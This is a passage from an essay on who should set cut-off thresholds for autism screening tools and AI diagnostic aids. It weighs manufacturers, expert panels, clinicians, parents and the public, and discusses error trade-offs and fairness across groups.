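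American rules don't explicitly require anyone to consider this. The order on autism diagnostic aids in the Federal Register (2022) requires a device's labelling to describe how the developer determined its cut-offs. A company could presumably comply by reporting that it chose cut-offs to meet certain accuracy targets, without justifying the targets. The order lists two risks of a false positive: inappropriate treatment, and a delay in diagnosing whatever condition the child does have. It doesn't mention distress. The labelling must include any expected or observed "adverse events and complications", which might cover distress, but a company is unlikely to observe any if it never asks parents how they felt.

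Manufacturers also have their own interests. A device that often returns "indeterminate" is harder to sell, and a company may worry more about a lawsuit over a missed child than about parents who were frightened for three months. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* asked Australian women to choose between imaginary screening programmes, and they preferred software owned by the health department to software owned by a company that profited from it, especially an international one. The results imply that internationally owned software would have to outperform about 38 more of every 100 radiologists to make up for its ownership. The study measured trust in the owner rather than views about thresholds, but the owner often sets the threshold.

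### Expert panels

An expert panel can publish its evidence and reasoning, apply the same rule to everyone, and keep out people who profit from a particular test. But it is distant from the families, and the panels that have considered developmental screening disagreed even though they had similar evidence.

Some expert standards don't account for how bad each error is. According to *A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds*, the consensus minimum for developmental and behavioural screens is 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. In the invented group of 10,000 toddlers, a test that just met this minimum would correctly flag 210 children and wrongly flag 2,910, about 14 false alarms for each child found. Using the test would be better than flagging nobody if a correct flag did 20 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, but worse if it did only ten times as much. A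 panel that checked only sensitivity and specificity would approve the test in both cases.

The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends referring children who screen positive. If doctors follow this recommendation, whoever sets the questionnaire's cut-off also sets the threshold for referral, even if they were thinking only about accuracy. *Is a Positive Developmental-Behavioral Screening Score Sufficient to Justify Referral?* argues that a positive result is not always enough, and that doctors need more training in making referral decisions with families.

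Panels can do more to find out what the people affected want. The European Commission's breast screening guidelines use a framework whose criteria include how much those people value each outcome. To provide evidence on this, Mathioudakis and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of 12,174 women's preferences. A panel on autism screening could commission a similar review, though it would need to include both parents and autistic people, whose views may conflict.

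### Clinicians

A family's doctor may know that a boy's mother is already worried, that his hearing test is next week, or that the local waiting list is a year long. A fixed cut-off takes none of this into account, and doctors often overrule it. Across nine trials of developmental and behavioural screening, the 2016 simulation study found that doctors referred about 60% of the children who screened positive (margin of error 44% to 75%). The share ranged from 10% to 86%, though the lowest figure comes from a trial with a sample of only 54. The trials screened for different problems, including depression, so doctors' thresholds can't explain all of the variation. But a flagged child's chance of referral depends heavily on where she is screened.

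In the simulation, a doctor estimates how serious a child's difficulties are, then compares the estimate with a personal threshold for referral. If she learns that she missed a child, she regrets it and lowers the threshold. She raises it if she learns that a referral was unnecessary. Because she seldom hears about the children she misses, her threshold gradually rises. The researchers then changed one part of the simulation at a time.

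| Change to the simulated doctors | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 92% |
| They assess children more accurately | 60% | 94% |
| They regret a missed child ten times as much as a wrong referral, instead of three times | 57% | 83% |
| They hear about 80% of the children they miss, instead of 27% | 61% | 81% |
| All three | 84% | 83% |

With more accurate assessments, the simulated doctors could have reached about 85% on both measures. Instead they raised their thresholds, so they made few unnecessary referrals but still missed 40% of the children with a disorder. The researchers had adjusted the model to match how well real doctors detect these disorders, so the first row is not independent evidence that the model is right. The other rows are predictions that a trial could test. The prediction about feedback would be a good one to test first, since a clinic could tell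 its doctors about missed children without changing the screening tool.

The simulated thresholds also rose and fell over time. If real doctors behave like this, a doctor who has just learned that she missed a child might refer the next borderline toddler but send a similar one home a year later, and the parents would have no way of knowing that her threshold had changed.

Doctors also disagree about how bad each error is. Clinicians gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds between 5% and 40% for major ovarian surgery. A clinician who chose 5% was in effect accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and one who chose 40% was accepting one and a half. These are extremes, and some of the difference may come from local conditions. But if doctors differ even half as much about autism referrals, two families with the same values and similar children could get different advice.

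### Parents

Parents live with the result, and they don't all dread the same mistake. One mother would put up with any number of false alarms to avoid losing a year of help for her son, while another knows that a vague warning would keep her awake for months. A clinic could ask about this before screening and apply a lower or higher cut-off. For each family in the invented group, the choice would look like this:

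| Cut-off | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that the child has the condition and the test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| High | 4.9% | 1.2% |

The clinic would have to ask every family in advance, because asking only the parents of borderline children whether they want to know would reveal that their child's score was borderline. If families chose between the low and middle cut-offs in this example, the choice would affect the results of only the 1,224 children who score between them. About 88% of families would answer a difficult question that made no difference to their result.

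Some parents would find the question harder than others. A parent who reads English poorly, or has never had to compare 0.3% with 1.2%, is more likely to accept whatever the clinic suggests. Small changes in wording could also affect the answers, because "a 99% chance of avoiding a missed diagnosis" sounds much better than "a 1% chance of missing it". A clinic would therefore need a sensible default for parents with no clear preference, and someone other than those parents would have to choose it.

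Another problem is that parents are choosing for someone else. Wandrey (2025) raises this problem in *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, about the brain-injured patients Birch discusses. Replying to a proposal that the patient's own preferences should determine which error a test tries hardest to avoid, she points out that relatives cannot always predict what a patient would want, and that having to decide burdens them. She would keep patients' values out of evidence gathering and let them guide the response to the evidence.

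A toddler has no settled preferences for his parents to predict, so they have to judge his interests, which may conflict with their own. If a father picks a high threshold to protect himself from worry and the test then misses his daughter, she suffers most of the harm. He may also blame himself for years, which he would have less reason to do if the clinic had chosen. These are good reasons to limit how far parents can raise the threshold. Wandrey's approach suggests that parents' preferences are better used to decide what happens after a flag. Parents of a child with a borderline score could choose between an assessment now and another check in three months, based on their own child's result instead of an abstract risk.

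### The public and autistic people

Taxpayers fund many screening programmes, and most families who get a result will never need the help that screening leads to. That is a reason to ask the public how many false alarms are acceptable, but survey answers are hard to turn into a threshold. In the survey described earlier, most women would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. Among 1,000 women, that means about 194 false alarms and 30 cancers, or between six and seven false alarms for each cancer. These women would therefore rather have that screening than none, but a panel setting a cut-off needs to know whether they would accept 10 or 20 more false alarms to find one more cancer, and their answer doesn't show that.

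The answers also depend on who replies and how well they understand the question. Mathioudakis and colleagues describe a British survey about overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. More educated women would accept more overdiagnosis, and women over 50 would accept less than younger women. More than one in ten respondents said they would accept overdiagnosis of the entire population, which suggests they misunderstood the question.

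In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary citizens hears from experts who disagree, questions them over a day or more, and then recommends a policy. In a New Zealand jury that Charlotte Paul and colleagues described in 2008, eleven women considered whether the government should offer mammograms to all women in their forties. Most were in favour at first, but nearly all voted against it after hearing the evidence. Eleven people can't represent a country, and one persuasive witness may sway a jury. Even so, the change suggests that a quick survey can record opinions that people would abandon if they knew more.

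A jury on autism screening should hear from autistic adults, some of whom know what it is like to go undiagnosed as a child. They may also disagree with clinicians about what counts as a benefit. An adult who spent twenty years thinking she was lazy or rude may value an early diagnosis highly, even if therapy would have done little for her. Another may object to therapy that taught him to hide how he naturally behaves, and so think early treatment does less good than the trials suggest. Autistic people who speak little or not at all may have quite different needs from those able to give evidence, so the jury should also hear from the people who care for them.

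Families who had a false alarm are the most likely to be left out of the decision. Parents of autistic children have charities and support groups, but parents whose child was cleared after six months have little reason to form one. A body that invites comments from interested organisations will therefore hear much more about missed diagnoses than about false alarms. To hear from parents who had a false alarm, it would have to find them through clinic records and ask them directly.

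### One threshold, different error rates

Raising a threshold spares some families a false alarm, but it also makes the test miss children in other families who have the condition. The first group can't compensate the second, and few people in either group will know that the change affected them.

A threshold can still be fair to both groups, because before screening no family knows which group it will be in. If the threshold gives every child the best prospects given what is known then, the clinic can defend it even to parents whose child it later misses. This defence is much weaker when some families face worse odds from the start. In Philadelphia, the checklist wrongly flagged Black and Asian children several times as often as white children, although the threshold was the same for all.

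When a condition is more common in one group than another, no choice of threshold can give an imperfect test the same sensitivity, specificity and PPV in both. For example, if 2% of one group of 1,000 children and 6% of another have a condition, a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% in both groups would have a PPV of 8% in the first and 22% in the second. To raise the first group's PPV to 22%, the test would have to cut the false alarms there from 196 to about 63 while still finding the same 18 children. A higher threshold could reduce the false alarms, but the test would usually miss some of the 18 as well.

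It makes more sense to treat children alike when they have the same chance of having the condition, which can require different cut-off scores. Suppose a score implies a 2% chance of autism for an average toddler. If the score is equally informative for the younger sibling of an autistic child, it implies a chance of about 14% for the sibling, who started with a 20% chance. On the values used earlier, a clinic should flag the sibling but not the average toddler. Few people would object to a lower cut-off for siblings.

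Separate cut-offs by race are much harder to justify, because the figures behind them may be wrong. In Philadelphia, the checklist's PPV was 24% for white children and 12% for Black children. But if the medical records contained only half of the autism diagnoses that flagged Black children should have had, their true PPV would also be 24%. Raising the cut-off for Black children to close the apparent gap would then miss more children in a group that already tends to be diagnosed late. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* warns that the method of choosing a threshold can introduce bias, as it would here.

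The harms may also differ between groups. A family with little money may wait longer for an assessment and lose wages to attend it, which makes a false alarm worse and favours a higher cut-off. But the child may have fewer other chances of being noticed, which makes a correct flag more valuable and favours a lower one. Without measurements, we can't tell which matters more. Clinics could still reduce some of the unfairness by translating the questionnaire properly and always doing the follow-up interview. These steps correct misunderstandings without requiring anyone to decide how much a child's race should count.

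### Dividing the decision

American clinicians in one survey didn't agree on who should set thresholds for AI, but very few would leave it to the companies. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 people who prescribe drugs about AI systems that could write prescriptions without a doctor. They asked who should decide how uncertain such a system must be before it passes a case to a clinician. No option won a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies representing several interests together got 59.5%, and AI companies got 5.3%. Most respondents worked in one hospital system and the survey didn't include patients, so this is weak evidence about what the public would want.

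The decision has several parts, and different people can take them. The table compares three ways of doing this.

| Arrangement | Who weighs the two errors | Who sets the cut-off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The manufacturer, with a regulator's approval | The manufacturer | Ignores local waiting times, and may ignore distress |
| Public range | A public body with parents and autistic members | Each clinic, within the range | Families in different places get different cut-offs |
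| Public range with family choice | The same body, then each family | The clinic, at the family's request | Every family has to answer a hard question |

The public range seems the best of these for toddlers. Suppose the body decides that finding one more child is worth at least 10 false alarms but no more than 20. With the invented test, moving from the high cut-off to the middle one adds about 10 false alarms for each extra child found, and moving from the middle to the low one adds about 19. So clinics could use either the middle or the low cut-off, but the high one would be too strict. A clinic that can assess children within a month might choose the low cut-off, while one with a long queue might choose the middle one. Each should publish its choice and its waiting time, so that a long queue doesn't become a permanent excuse for missing children.

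Manufacturers would then supply the figures instead of choosing the threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital AI programme, PREDICT, that already works this way. Its developers show the clinical team the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and the team chooses one. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* takes a similar approach to software that decides which mammograms radiologists can skip. In its simulation, one threshold would save radiologists from reading 85,220 mammograms but miss between 121 and 223 cancers, depending on how one counts them. A more cautious threshold would save 41,127 readings and miss at most 49 cancers, and the researchers deliberately don't recommend either threshold.

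Both examples count staff time, which hospitals already measure. For developmental screening, the table should also show how many families would get a false alarm and, once someone has measured it, how many would still be worried six months later. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal for labels that show how a medical AI system behaves when people's values differ. A label on a screening tool could give the number of extra false alarms its threshold allows in order to find one more child.

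Regulators could use the same number to check later changes. In the Canvas Dx example, the change would pass because the new thresholds found 34 more autistic children and added only eight false alarms, far fewer than 10 for each extra child. A change that added 300 false alarms to find ten more children would fail, even if the PPV stayed above its target.

Whoever sets the range should also accept responsibility for the errors it allows. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, clinicians mostly held organisations more responsible than individuals when an AI system's prescription harmed a patient. They held the patient least responsible, even though the patient had agreed to the system's use. Screening should follow the same principle. A doctor who kept to the public range should not take the blame for every child it missed, and neither should a mother who chose an option the clinic offered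 her.
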